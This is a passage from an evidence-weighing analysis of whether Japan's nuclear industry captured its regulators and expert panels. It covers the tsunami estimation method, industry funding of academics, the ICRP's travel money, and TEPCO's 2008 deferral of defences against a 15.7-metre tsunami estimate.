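If Soeda is right, the industry's action and intent are much clearer than in the blackout case. FEPC wanted particular words changed, and it cited public alarm, not a mistake in the seismology. But the lobbying seems to have failed, because the published guideline kept the principle. Anyone alleging consistent capture would have to count this among the disputes the utilities lost. The loss did them little harm, though, because the ministries had written the guideline for local disaster planning, and TEPCO worked out for itself what it meant for the reactors.

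### The civil engineers' method

According to Soeda, FEPC then set up a tsunami subcommittee within the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 1999 to give its own approach to tsunamis some authority. In February 2002 the subcommittee published a standard method for estimating the highest tsunami to be expected at a nuclear plant.

Engineers using the method started with past tsunamis that had left reliable traces of their height. From these they worked out "wave sources", models of the earthquakes that move the sea floor and produce tsunamis. They varied the details of each source, calculated how the waves would travel to the plant, and designed for the highest result. The method also allowed for tsunamis that experts expected but that had not yet happened. However, the Science Council found that the map of Pacific sources in the method's reference material had none along the trench off Fukushima.

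For Fukushima Daiichi the method gave 5.7 metres. The Science Council's chronology shows how the figure changed over the years, measured from a harbour datum slightly below mean sea level:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Chilean tsunami of 1960, as measured nearby | 3.1 m | Built on ground at least 10 m high |
| 1994 | Review after the 1993 tsunami off Hokkaido | 3.5 m | Nothing |
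| 1998 | The 1997 guideline | 4.7–4.8 m | Nothing |
| 2000 | Twice the calculated height, as a trial | About 10 m | Reported the result to the trade ministry |
| 2002 | The civil engineers' method | 5.7 m | Raised the seawater pumps, among other works |
| 2009 | The same method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m | Sealed the pump motors |

Seismologists' beliefs before 2011 offer an innocent explanation for the absence of a source off Fukushima. *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Cabinet committee's final report, draws on interviews about those beliefs. Many seismologists assumed that earthquakes repeat past patterns. In 2002 they expected earthquakes off Fukushima to reach no more than about magnitude 7.5 and to occur nearer the coast than the trench.

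Experts disagreed about "tsunami earthquakes", which happen close to an ocean trench and raise much larger waves than expected from their shaking. Shimazaki Kunihiko, a prominent seismologist, argued that one could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, because the historical record was too short to rule it out. Others expected them only in particular areas.

The timing also suggests that an engineer with no ties to a utility could have drawn the same map in early 2002. The government's long-term evaluation, which supported Shimazaki's view, appeared in July 2002, five months after the method. The Central Disaster Management Council had the evaluation when it chose which earthquakes the country should prepare for, and in 2006 it still left out tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima. Its secretariat had proposed excluding zones with no record of large earthquakes.

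The later handling of the map is harder to excuse. The Science Council found that the method had no procedure for quickly incorporating new findings about wave sources. The civil engineers did recognise the disagreement in a follow-up study, which estimated the probability of tsunamis of different heights and allowed for both opinions. TEPCO used this study to conclude that the annual chance of a tsunami above its design height was roughly 1 in 10,000, and that the risk of core damage was not high. It continued to base its design height on the 2002 method.

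Shimazaki (2021) rejects the innocent explanation. In *How was the long-term forecast of tsunami earthquake distorted?*, he gives the method as an example of how "TEPCO and related forces distorted the science". His opinion deserves weight, but it was his own side's view that the map left out, and the abstract does not describe how anyone distorted the science. After the 2011 earthquake contradicted his theory of why tsunami earthquakes occur, he withdrew it, as the Cabinet committee's chapter notes. The possibility he had warned of was still a good reason for caution.

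The lack of a safety margin is a better complaint, because it doesn't depend on who was right about the trench. Engineers varied the details of each earthquake source, which allowed for some error in the earthquakes on the map but not for an earthquake missing from it. According to Soeda, the subcommittee added no safety factor to the result.

The utilities had a reason to dislike a safety margin. In TEPCO's trial calculation of 2000, the emergency seawater pumps failed when the water reached 6 metres. A margin of only 10 per cent would have raised the estimate from 5.7 metres to about 6.3 metres, enough to disable the pumps. Doubling the estimate would have given 11.4 metres, well above the ground around Units 1 to 4. The calculation establishes a motive, but not what the utilities' representatives did about it. We would also need to know whether anyone on the panel proposed a margin and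 who argued against it.

### Who sat on the panel, and who paid

Counts of the subcommittee's industry members differ because they refer to different years and different groups of people. Japan Press Weekly's *Power industry formulated tsunami guidelines for N-plants* (2011) found that 12 of the 41 members in April 2011 were from power companies, including three from TEPCO and four from a TEPCO subsidiary. Soeda, writing about the 2002 method, says that more than half came from "the nuclear power industry", a phrase that can also cover reactor makers, contractors and the industry's research bodies. Nine such members in addition to the 12 would make a majority of 41, so the two counts are compatible. Neither source lists the 2002 members, however, and the exact industry share when the panel adopted its method remains uncertain.

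Soeda also states that the industry covered all the subcommittee's expenses. This is plausible, but it rests on his account alone.

The president of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, Sakata Kenji, answered its critics on 10 May 2011 in a statement that did not mention money. Sakata acknowledged that many members came from power companies, but said they were specialists in plant safety who could say, as practitioners, what figures a designer needed. He objected that the critics had looked only at the list of members and ignored the content. He said the method worked objectively and systematically from past tsunamis to wave sources to a calculated height, which left no room for interests to enter.

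Sakata was right that a list of members doesn't prove that a standard is bad, since any panel on reactor design needs people who know reactors. But his claim about interests is wrong, as a 2008 TEPCO calculation shows. The company took the model of the earthquake behind the great Meiji Sanriku tsunami, moved it south to the trench off Fukushima, and estimated a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The choice of source added 10 metres to the estimate, and it was a matter of judgement, as was the choice to add no margin. Interests could easily have influenced both choices, but the society's statement doesn't help to establish whether they did.

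The method comes closer to capture than the blackout rule does. If Soeda is right, the industry founded the panel, paid for it and supplied many of its members, and NISA then adopted the result as a standard. Under the 1997 guideline, planners were supposed to consider the largest earthquake that current science allowed, and a map with nothing along the trench off Fukushima looks like a retreat from that principle. Yet the method also led TEPCO to raise its design height and alter its pumps, and many seismologists would have accepted the map. The Science Council blamed academic societies concerned with nuclear safety for a lack of imagination about natural hazards, a serious fault but one that can arise without lobbying.

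### Active faults and "cooperative members"

From 2001 to 2006, an NSC committee revised the guideline on earthquake-resistant design. One dispute was over how recently a fault must have moved to count as active. A longer period means engineers must consider more faults near a plant, and may have to design the plant for stronger shaking. The 1981 guideline generally went back 50,000 years, and experts discussed extending this to as much as 130,000.

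FEPC planned to respond by asking "the cooperative members" of the committee for a practical counter-proposal that would be "less influential to present power plants", according to a document that Soeda quotes. He adds that FEPC supported particular members so that they would speak for the industry.

The FEPC document is the most damaging evidence about the experts. It shows that FEPC knew what result it wanted, expected certain committee members to help, and wanted the proposal to come from them. It describes a plan to supply something very close to the position that an academic would then defend. Anyone reading the committee's minutes would have seen only one specialist disagreeing with another.

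But this was only a plan, and Soeda's abstract does not name the cooperative members or say whether they did as FEPC hoped. FEPC may also have called a member cooperative because he already thought 130,000 years excessive before anyone from the industry spoke to him. The utilities appear to have lost on the main point, since the guideline that the NSC issued in September 2006 covers faults active since the late Pleistocene, which began roughly 130,000 years ago. The Diet commission still thought lobbying had weakened the guideline as a whole, so FEPC may have done better on other points. The dispute over faults is strong evidence that FEPC intended to influence the rule, but weak evidence that its lobbying worked.

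Unlike the 1981 version, the new guideline also required a plant's safety functions to survive a very rare tsunami that experts could still reasonably expect. The Science Council notes that the guideline was much less specific about tsunamis than about shaking. Utilities therefore kept using the civil engineers' method and its 2002 map when they checked their plants against the new guideline.

Some experts did not cooperate with the industry. Miyasaka summarises a government working group's meeting on 24 June 2009 about TEPCO's interim report on the earthquake safety of its plants. A member asked why the report left out the Jogan tsunami, which had devastated the north-eastern coast in 869. TEPCO answered that there were few signs of damage and that it considered Jogan a topic for research. It preferred to base its design on a magnitude 7.5 earthquake from 1938. A member pointed out that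 government geologists put the Jogan earthquake at about magnitude 8.5.

NISA's secretariat ended the discussion by promising that the final report would take Jogan into account. Less than a month later, a NISA panel approved the interim reports, and the NSC then endorsed them. Miyasaka found no record that the NSC had discussed the tsunami. The expert was free to object, but officials left the objection for a final report that TEPCO still had not delivered in March 2011. The minutes record the objection, so not every academic on these committees deferred to the industry.

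### The earthquake panel's draft

The government's earthquake panel had been revising its long-term evaluation of the Japan Trench since 2009. Soeda reports that by 3 March 2011, days before the accident, the panel's secretariat had shown the unpublished revision to the power industry. TEPCO asked for wording that would leave it uncertain whether earthquakes like Jogan happened repeatedly. The secretariat agreed without consulting the panel's members.

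On this account, a draft was followed by a request from the company and then a milder draft, a sequence that the other files lack. We can say what the public interest was without knowing how often such earthquakes recur, because readers of a scientific assessment are entitled to the scientists' opinion. TEPCO had a large financial interest in a different opinion.

The altered draft cannot have caused the lack of defences at Fukushima Daiichi, because the earthquake panel did not regulate nuclear plants and the tsunami came only eight days later. Utilities were also not the only ones who wanted such texts softened. When the panel issued its original evaluation in July 2002, the Cabinet Office's disaster-management section had it add a warning about the limits of the data, as the Cabinet committee's chapter records. One altered draft does not amount to consistent or repeated capture, though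 FEPC's attempt in 1997 makes it more serious.

In both cases the industry approached a secretariat rather than the scientists. A secretariat also asked for the composition on blackouts in 1992, and another put off the question about Jogan in 2009. The officials drafted the texts, ran the meetings and dealt with the companies between meetings, while the experts joined the discussions and lent their authority to the result. A company that could influence the secretariat did not need to persuade the experts, and in March 2011 the seismologists whose assessment TEPCO wanted changed were not asked.

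## Money and career records: how far academics and officials depended on the industry

FEPC's plan on active faults relied on "cooperative members" of the committee, experts it did not employ. Money is an obvious explanation for their cooperation. Utilities and reactor makers gave university engineers donations, research contracts, fees and travel, and hired their students. Much of what the public knows about this comes from information requests that reporters filed with state universities after the accident. The record is therefore fairly good on donations, which passed through university accounts, but poor on most other payments.

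Carpenter and Moss would treat these funding and career records as evidence of motive, which doesn't by itself prove capture. The degree of dependence is still worth measuring, because a laboratory that gets 2% of its budget from a utility can risk annoying the company, while one that gets half probably can't.

### Ways of paying an academic

Donations are the best documented channel. A company gave money to a university and named the professor who would receive it. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Experts on nuclear panel got funds from power industry*, the professor had to tell the university how he spent the money, but did not have to tell the company. This was legal, and unlike in a contract, the company asked for nothing in return. But it could stop donating at any time without explanation, so a professor who hoped for the same sum the next year had some reason to stay on good terms with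 the company.

With commissioned or joint research, the company pays for specific work under a contract. The professor can fairly say he earned the money, though he may also want the next contract. An endowed chair creates more dependence, because the company funds a university post and therefore somebody's salary, usually for a fixed period. The published totals don't separate chairs from other gifts, so they don't show how many posts the industry supported.

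Fees are the least transparent form of industry payment. Soeda reports that TEPCO had long paid a "technical instruction fee" when it met seismologists involved in regulating nuclear plants, but he gives no names or amounts. He adds that donations and joint research had been disclosed, but not payments for technical instruction, lectures, meals or travel. These undisclosed payments were the most likely to benefit academics personally.

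Hiring graduates costs the industry nothing extra, but nuclear engineering departments need those jobs to attract students. A notice by the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2025), lists, for each new commissioner, industry donations over three years and the number of supervised students who went to work for nuclear companies. Shimane Prefecture's notice of May 2018 announces the same two kinds of information about its nuclear safety advisers. Neither notice goes back far enough to show where professors' students went before the accident.

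Before 2012, government panels asked their members for very little information about industry money or posts. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began to require declarations from its outside experts in October 2012. Its rule, as revised in 2013, covers the three years before an appointment. Experts must report any post in the industry, any donation to their research or laboratory, and personal pay of 500,000 yen or more a year from any one company. The form also covers commissioned and joint research. An expert who took lecture fees of 400,000 yen from each of three utilities would therefore have no personal pay to declare.

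Declarations also depend on experts filling them in correctly. In 2017 the regulator's secretariat corrected those of Yamanaka Shinsuke, a member of the regulator's nuclear fuel panel, who had left out research money from two fuel companies for fiscal 2014. He reported the error himself, but by then the wrong figures had gone to the Diet with the papers on his nomination to a post that required its consent.

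### The universities' 1.74 billion yen

The Japan Times published the broadest figures, which Kyodo News had obtained from eight state universities. In the five years to fiscal 2011, utilities, reactor makers and related bodies gave these universities 1.74 billion yen, about 21 million dollars at the time. The University of Tokyo received 560 million yen, Tohoku 417 million, Nagoya 251 million and Kyoto 212 million. Tokyo Institute of Technology, Kyushu, Osaka and Hokkaido shared the remaining 304 million. The universities said researchers had spent the money on items such as equipment and conference travel.

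Tokyo's share comes to 112 million yen a year, or about 1.4 million dollars. The disclosure covered only the gifts, not departmental budgets, so it doesn't show whether the university's nuclear engineers depended on this money. Some of it may also have gone to other research that utilities had reasons to support.

Even a good departmental budget might be misleading, because donors directed most of the money to particular researchers. One laboratory could have depended on it while another in the same department received nothing. The figures show that the industry gave the leading universities steady and sizeable support, but not that any of them would have struggled without it.

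TEPCO stopped donating after the accident, but Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, which makes reactors, continued its gifts to two professors, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Nuclear regulatory experts receive donations from nuclear power industries* (2012). In 2012 both professors were helping to write the new safety standards.

### Who on the panels had taken money

Reporters at the *Asahi Shimbun* checked the members of three panels against university records for fiscal 2006 to 2010. The NRA itself published information on a fourth panel.

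| Panel | Subject | Members with industry money | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission task force | National nuclear policy | 3 of 28 | 18.39 million yen over five years |
| Fukui Prefecture safety panel | Plants in the prefecture | 5 of 12 | 14.9 million yen over five years |
| Monju panel | The Monju fast breeder reactor | 3 of 7 | 16.1 million yen over five years |
| NRA standards team, 2012 | New safety standards for reactors | 4 of 6 outside experts | 51.72 million yen over about three years |

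The last total is probably so much larger mainly because it includes research contracts and fees as well as donations. The other three totals may therefore understate what the industry paid.

The Atomic Energy Commission, part of the Cabinet Office, set up a task force in November 2010 to draft national nuclear policy. After the accident, the members had to discuss how far Japan should reduce its reliance on reactors. Among them, Yamaguchi Akira of Osaka University had received 8.24 million yen from the nuclear industry, Yamana Hajimu of Kyoto University 6.15 million and Tanaka Satoru of the University of Tokyo 4 million. Yamana received part of his in February 2011, when he was already a member.

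All three defended nuclear power in the meetings. When a member called spent-fuel recycling a failure, Yamana replied that Japan should go on developing fast reactors. Ban Hideyuki, an antinuclear campaigner who also sat on the task force, complained that the three spoke as if the accident had never happened. But most nuclear engineers would probably have defended nuclear power without a donation. The commission's secretariat said it had chosen the men for their professional knowledge, and it did not require members to report donations.

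The conflict of interest was sharper in Fukui, which had 14 reactors, more than any other prefecture. In the spring of 2012 the government wanted to restart two reactors at Kansai Electric's Oi plant, and prefectural officials expected to consult their safety panel first. Asahi Shimbun's *Fukui nuclear panel members took utility-linked grants* found that four members had received 7.9 million yen from the Kansai Genshiryoku Kondankai. Kansai Electric had helped to found this industry association, and one of the utility's vice-presidents had chaired it until that January. The four members knew of its ties to the utility. A fifth member, Meshii Toshiyuki of the University of Fukui, had received 5 million yen from Mitsubishi Heavy, which built the Oi plant, and 2 million from Japan Atomic Power, which ran another plant in the prefecture.

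Three of the five accepted money after joining the panel. This looks worse than accepting a grant beforehand, because the donor already knew the recipient would be judging its plants.

Mishima Kaichirō received 3 million yen as a professor of reactor engineering at Kyoto, but his later job was a far closer tie than any grant. In 2009 he became head of a research arm of a wholly owned Kansai Electric subsidiary, and a year later he joined the Fukui panel that assessed Kansai Electric's reactors. The NRA's rule would normally keep someone in his position from reviewing that company's plants, but Fukui did not even ask prospective members about industry money.

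In November 2011, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, which operated the Monju reactor, appointed a panel to examine the reactor's stress test. It did so on the science minister's instructions and did not check the members' funding first. Otani's *3 experts on Monju panel received donations from industry* reported that the panel's chairman, Kataoka Isao of Osaka University, had received 4.5 million yen. Takeda Toshikazu of the University of Fukui had received 9.8 million yen, partly from Mitsubishi Heavy, which had built Monju and held a 160-million-yen contract for the stress test. The agency said it would consider replacing members if their funding could affect the evaluation.

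### The recipients' reply

The professors who commented on their own impartiality all denied that the money had influenced them. Nishimoto Kazutoshi, a welding professor on the Fukui panel, had received 3.6 million yen. He said he had spent it on "purely neutral research" and had nothing to feel guilty about. Mishima said he would not bend his judgement just because he worked in the industry. Meshii left it to the panel to decide whether the contributions were proper.

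These denials are probably sincere, but they are weak evidence. If Kwak is right about cultural capture, people absorb the views of those they work with without noticing, so a professor could not reliably judge his own independence.

A better defence is that the payments were small compared with what a reactor restart was worth to the industry. Yamaguchi received about 1.65 million yen (roughly 21,000 dollars) a year in donations, which paid for research. The Kansai association gave 58.95 million yen to at least 37 academics at four universities, an average of at most 320,000 yen a year each.

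Members of the three panels that the newspaper checked had received about 49 million yen in total, less than 3 per cent of what the industry gave the eight universities over nearly the same period. Some of the other recipients may have sat on other committees, but the pattern looks more like support for a whole discipline than an attempt to buy votes on these panels. Such support could serve the industry without any improper request, because a ministry looking for a reactor specialist would often find somebody who had taken the industry's money and who might well have shared its opinions anyway.

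To show that a payment changed a position, an investigator could compare what a professor said before and after the payment, or compare funded and unfunded members of the same panel. The second method would suit the Fukui panel, where five of the twelve members are known recipients. The press reports name the recipients and the amounts and, for the task force, quote a few remarks, but none makes either comparison or cites a study that does.

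A careful comparison would also face a selection problem. Companies fund researchers whose work they find useful, and those researchers are likely to favor nuclear power already. Funded professors might therefore defend it more often than others even if no donation changed anyone's mind. Comparing each professor's views before and after the first payment would help, provided the earlier views were on record.

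### The standards team and a disputed 27 million yen

The fourth panel mattered most for safety, because it was writing the rules reactors would have to meet before restarting. Six of its 16 members were outside experts, and in November 2012 the NRA disclosed that four of those six had received money from the industry.

The press disagreed about who had received the most. Arab News reported that Yamamoto Akio of Nagoya University had received 27.14 million yen, including 6.28 million from a TEPCO subsidiary, and that Yamaguchi, who had also sat on the Atomic Energy Commission's task force, had received 10 million. AFP's *Nuclear industry funded Japan's safety experts* (2012), citing Kyodo, reported that Yamaguchi had received at least 27.14 million and Yamamoto 10.1 million. Confirming who received which amount would require the forms the two professors filed in 2012.

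It seems likely that the larger sum was Yamamoto's, as in the first version, and that somebody swapped the names. Arab News included 3 million yen from Mitsubishi Heavy in Yamaguchi's total, and Japan Press Weekly reported that the company had given him a million yen a year since 2009. AFP named Japan Atomic Power as a source of Yamamoto's 10.1 million, but Japan Press Weekly listed that company among Yamaguchi's donors. The other two recipients are not in dispute. Abe Yutaka of Tsukuba University had received about 5 million yen, and Sugiyama Tomoyuki of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency about 3 million.

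*Akahata*, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, found further payments through information requests, which raised the total for the four from 51.72 to 58.96 million yen. The difference does not necessarily mean that anyone hid money, because the declarations covered only about three years and some of the donations the newspaper described went back to 2006.

The NRA replied that it had selected the members according to its rules and saw no problem. Those rules barred experts from reviewing a particular plant if they had worked for the company concerned or taken substantial personal pay from it. Experts had to declare donations to their laboratories, but these did not disqualify them, and the bar did not apply to experts working on general standards.

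The NRA had some choice of reactor specialists, since two of the outside experts on its 2012 team had no industry money to report. But two who did have such money still have roles at the NRA. Yamamoto's declaration of April 2024, for the NRA's expert committees on reactor and fuel safety, again reports payments or research money that he had to declare, and Sugiyama is now one of the NRA's commissioners.

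### Paid travel for radiation experts

The Diet commission's full report, which is about 600 pages long, has one sentence on industry-paid travel by radiation scientists. Sakiyama Hisako, a medical doctor on the commission, pointed the sentence out to a reporter, and Kageyama (2012) followed it up in *AP Exclusive*.

The scientists belonged to the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice governments use to set exposure limits. Its Japanese members also sat on the panels that set radiation policy for the prime minister's office and the education ministry. After the accident, their advice affected which families had to leave home and whether schoolchildren could play outside. Stricter limits would have meant more evacuations, and Sakiyama feared that the panels had set lenient ones to avoid the expense.

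Niwa Ohtsura, the only Japanese scientist on the ICRP's main committee, confirmed that the electricity industry paid for flights and hotels. The money came from FEPC through another radiation organisation. Niwa denied that it affected his science. He said members flew economy except on the longest routes, and that he had spent his own money on ICRP work.

FEPC's internal records are more troubling than an economy ticket, which would be a small bribe. The commission found that utilities had pressed Japanese ICRP members for lenient standards since at least 2007, and that FEPC officials rejoiced when their views appeared in the members' statements. Sakiyama wrote, in her own message at the end of the commission's Japanese report, that the documents show operators lobbying ICRP members to loosen regulation as much as possible.

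The industry's intention and action are both documented here, as Carpenter and Moss's test requires, but a shift in policy is less clear. In 2012 the ICRP still held that the risk from radiation reaches zero only when exposure does, a position that some of its Japanese members rejected. It recommended limiting radiation dose to 1 millisievert a year in normal times. Its 2007 recommendations gave a range of 20 to 100 millisieverts for emergencies, and Japan ordered evacuations at 20, the strictest figure in that range. Attributing this choice to lobbying would require evidence that the Japanese panels would otherwise have chosen a lower figure. FEPC's delight isn't such evidence, because lobbyists are inclined to believe that their lobbying worked.

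Sakai Kazuo, another member, studied low doses of radiation from 1999 to 2006 at a research institute that the utilities funded. By 2012 he wanted to debunk the view that even small doses do harm. He said he had expected pressure to produce favourable results and had made it clear before he was hired that he would not accept any such pressure. This may well be true, but the industry would have benefited just as much by finding a scientist who already doubted the accepted view and paying him to pursue those doubts. Sakai's views before 1999 would help to distinguish influence from selection, but Kageyama's article doesn't cover them.

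### Retired officials and the research agency

The usual suspicion about amakudari is that an official goes easy on a company because he hopes to work there later. Testing this for METI and the utilities would require knowing how many METI officials retired to utilities and how many of those had worked on nuclear safety rather than, say, trade. The decisions those officials made in their last years at the ministry would matter more than either number. A utility may hire a retired official as a reward for past favours, but it may also want his contacts or his knowledge of the rules.

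The evidence is firmer for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the state research body that ran the Monju reactor. Asahi Shimbun's *Power industry donated millions to influential research agency* reported that four of the agency's nine executive directors and auditors were former officials of the science ministry, which supervised it. This is amakudari in the ordinary sense, but the officials moved to a public body rather than a utility, so it suggests ties within the state more than capture by industry.

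The agency also played a large part in regulation. It supplied 15 of the NSC's 89 commissioners and examiners, more than the University of Tokyo did, and its staff sat on many of NISA's advisory groups. Power companies gave the agency 250 million yen over the four years to fiscal 2011. FEPC agreed on most of that sum with the agency, and set each utility's share according to how much electricity it generated.

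A former senior utility official, speaking anonymously, explained the donations to the newspaper by saying that the agency worked closely with the government on safety regulation and that keeping up a good relationship was an important job for FEPC. Such a statement of purpose from inside the industry is rare in these records. FEPC said that the donations supported research and training, and that the agency had asked for them. The agency did ask for them, and it specified the amounts.

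The agency probably did not need FEPC's donations. They came to about 60 million yen a year, and in fiscal 2011 the agency paid Mitsubishi Electric 25 times as much, 1.5 billion yen, for its work. The donations may have bought the industry goodwill, but they are very unlikely to have given it control of the agency.

Utilities also lent engineers to regulators. An engineer on loan may bring knowledge that the regulator badly needs, but he may also favor the company he will return to. A list of these engineers would show an opportunity to influence the rules. To find out whether anyone used it, an investigator would need the drafts they worked on, like the TEPCO text that ended up in the report on station blackouts.

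### The dissenters at Kyoto University

If the village rewarded academics who agreed with it, one would expect dissenters to have suffered. The best-known dissenters worked at Kyoto University's Research Reactor Institute in Kumatori, near Osaka. People called them the "Kumatori Gang of Six", after China's Gang of Four, because their critics regarded them as traitors to their profession.

Koide Hiroaki was one of the six. The translator Norma Field tells his story in her introduction to Koide (2019), *The Fukushima Nuclear Disaster and the Tokyo Olympics*. He enrolled in nuclear engineering at Tohoku University because he believed in the peaceful use of atomic energy. In 1970, in his third year, he turned against it after asking why the local utility wanted to build a plant in a remote fishing village when its customers were in the city of Sendai. He joined the Kyoto institute in 1974 and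 worked there until he retired in 2015, still an assistant professor, the lowest academic rank.

Koide has repeatedly denied that anyone put pressure on him, though critics of the village might call his 41 years without a promotion a punishment. His job was to measure radiation and oversee the disposal of radioactive waste. As long as he did it properly, he could spend the rest of his time as he liked, including on campaigns against nuclear power. He had nobody working under him, and Field writes that this suited him.

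Koide's denial deserves more weight than those of the professors who took donations, because a complaint would have helped his cause. It doesn't rule out a less visible penalty. Field describes the six as standing apart from promotions and lavish grants, and Koide may not have applied for what he expected to be refused. It would help to know whether he ever sought promotion, and how far colleagues in similar jobs who stayed out of politics had risen. Another useful fact would be whether any ministry considered the six for a safety committee, since critics could keep their jobs and still have no say in the rules.

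Kyoto University received 212 million yen from the power industry in the five years to fiscal 2011, and Yamana, Unesaki Hironobu of the Monju panel and Mishima had all taken industry money while working there. But the university also employed Koide and several like-minded colleagues for decades, so industry money evidently did not prevent open dissent there. Koide attributed this to the university's respect for the individual researcher. He said he could not have done the same at Tokyo, though he never worked there.

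## Court evidence: TEPCO's 2008 decision on the tsunami estimate

In July 2008 TEPCO put off defending Fukushima Daiichi against a tsunami that its own contractor had estimated at 15.7 metres. The engineers who had wanted the defences later described the decision in court. For this decision, their testimony is much better evidence than funding and career records, which do not show what TEPCO knew about tsunamis or what it did with that knowledge.

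The Diet, Cabinet and TEPCO inquiries all reported the estimate in 2012 but did not describe the dispute it caused inside the company. Prosecutors learned about the dispute in 2012 and 2013 but kept their findings confidential. Okuyama explains that the details became public only between 2017 and 2019, when TEPCO's engineers testified at the criminal trial of three former executives and the prosecutors' records went to the criminal and civil courts.

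The witnesses spoke years after the accident. The engineers had an obvious reason to say they had wanted a wall, and their managers had a reason to call the estimate doubtful. But the court files also contain internal papers and emails from 2008 and 2009, which nobody wrote with a trial in mind.

### Three earthquakes in 400 years

The dispute was over the long-term evaluation that the government's earthquake panel published in July 2002. The panel counted three tsunami earthquakes near the Japan Trench since 1600, two off Sanriku in the north (1611 and 1896) and one off Boso in the south (1677). It knew of none off Fukushima, which lies between the two areas. But the ocean plate sinks beneath Japan at a similar angle and depth along the whole trench, so the panel treated the trench as one zone and concluded that another such earthquake could happen anywhere in it.

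To calculate a probability, the panel assumed that these earthquakes follow a Poisson process, which means that they happen at random, at a constant average rate, however long it has been since the last one. Three earthquakes in about 400 years make a rate of 0.0075 a year. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then 1 − e^(−0.0075*t*):

- over 30 years, 1 − e^(−0.225) = 0.20, or 20 per cent;
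- over 50 years, 1 − e^(−0.375) = 0.31, or 31 per cent.

These results match the panel's published figures of around 20 and around 30 per cent, which appear in *2021 (Ju) 342*, the Supreme Court of Japan's June 2022 judgment on the state's liability for the accident.

The figures are for the whole trench. An earthquake of this kind ruptures a stretch about 200 kilometres long, roughly a quarter of the zone. If every stretch is equally likely to rupture, each has a quarter of the total rate. That means one earthquake per stretch about every 530 years, and a chance over 30 years of 1 − e^(−0.056), or 5.5 per cent, close to the 6 per cent usually given. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety goal for existing reactors is to limit severe core damage to about once in 10,000 years of operation. An earthquake off Fukushima would not necessarily melt a core, but a plant that couldn't survive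 the resulting flood would fall far short of that goal.

The 30-year figure is based on only three events, so a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 48 per cent. This assumes all three were tsunami earthquakes, but seismologists disagreed about the ones in 1611 and 1677. In March 2003 the panel graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, "slightly low".

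Several of the seismologists later gave their opinions for the lawsuits. A civil judgment published by MEXT, the science ministry, summarises these opinions without naming the seismologists. The panel's 2002 chairman said its conclusion had considerable problems and was not a consensus among experts. Another seismologist believed the panel had assumed the whole trench was alike because, for disaster prevention, a doubtful assessment seemed better than a blank on the map. A third had never expected an earthquake like the one in 1896 to occur off Fukushima, but accepted that nobody could rule it out and that a warning was worth giving. By contrast, the chairman of the subcommittee that drafted the evaluation said that scientists always disagree, and that a public panel is useful because it makes them settle on one conclusion.

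The tsunami subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers also asked experts about this in 2008, as part of its research on probabilities. Of the 39 people it approached, most of them its own members and secretaries, 34 replied. They divided a total weight of 1 among three possibilities:

| Possibility | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Tsunami earthquakes happen only where they have happened before | 0.40 |
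| They can happen anywhere along the trench, but with less slip in the south | 0.35 |
| They can happen anywhere, and as strongly in the south as in the north | 0.25 |

So even a panel with many members from the industry gave a weight of 0.60 to the idea that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. A seismologist could reasonably have doubted that one was coming and still wanted a reactor to withstand it. Shimazaki complains that seismologists in Japan were poorly taught in hazard analysis, the part of their subject that deals with this distinction.

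### The meeting of 31 July 2008

The 2006 backcheck required utilities to consider very rare tsunamis using the latest knowledge. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineering group decided that this included the long-term evaluation. In February 2008, TEPCO asked a committee member of the civil engineers' society for an opinion. According to the judgment that MEXT published, the expert replied that a large earthquake along the trench off Fukushima could not be ruled out, and that TEPCO should include it as a tsunami source.

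On 7 March Takao Makoto, an engineer in the group, told colleagues who worked on construction and equipment to expect a tsunami of 12 or 13 metres. Yoshida Masao, who headed the nuclear asset management department and would be in charge of the plant during the accident, heard about this. He remarked to the group's manager, Sakai Toshiaki, that the estimate was much higher than earlier ones. Sakai took this as disapproval and told Takao to brief their superiors earlier next time.

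The contractor's final figure was higher still, 15.7 metres at the south-eastern edge of the site. The calculation put the water about 2.6 metres deep beside Unit 4's reactor building. On the eastern side, which faces the sea, the wave stayed below the ground level of 10 metres. The engineers began to study an offshore breakwater and a seawall on the site.

Their managers did not believe the figure. Yamashita Kazuhiko, Yoshida's deputy, told prosecutors that the 15.7-metre estimate had made him very uncomfortable and that he had thought it unrealistic to defend against a tsunami that high. Yoshida, who described himself as almost an amateur in the subject, had told the Cabinet's inquiry in 2011 that "academics can say it's possible as much as they like", but that this was no basis for designing anything.

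On 31 July 2008 the engineers met Muto Sakae, the deputy head of the nuclear division. He decided to ask the civil engineers' society to study the long-term evaluation, and to leave the design height unchanged until the society answered. Takao testified that he had not expected this and "lost heart". His subordinate, Kaneto Toshimichi, said he had been fairly sure the study would still point to a large tsunami, because TEPCO had no technical grounds for overturning the panel's view. Kaneto thought the company would eventually build defences, a little late. Sakai saw the decision as "buying time".

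There is a defence of Muto's decision. The earthquake panel had said that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima, but it had not supplied a model of the fault that engineers could use, so TEPCO's contractor had borrowed that of the 1896 earthquake. In slides presented in August 2017, a subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan questioned whether this was sound science, and pointed out that TEPCO calculated only 8.9 to 9.2 metres that year from a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami. (Its members included Yagawa, the chairman of TEPCO's outside panel.)

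This defence explains why TEPCO might want a study, but not why it should do nothing in the meantime. If TEPCO took the estimate seriously enough to commission research, it could also have sealed some doors while it waited for the results. Yamashita admitted to prosecutors that there were no particular scientific grounds for overruling the engineers.

The referral also blocked later attempts. In July 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team from across the department, because they knew about seawalls but not reactors, and nobody else was working on the plant's defences as a whole. Sakai consulted the manager in charge of the seismic design of equipment, who asked whether he could take a problem with no fixed water level to manufacturers who were already busy. Sakai had to agree that he could not. His group could not fix the water level because Muto had sent that question to the society, and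 other groups would not start designing without a fixed level. The company turned the proposal down.

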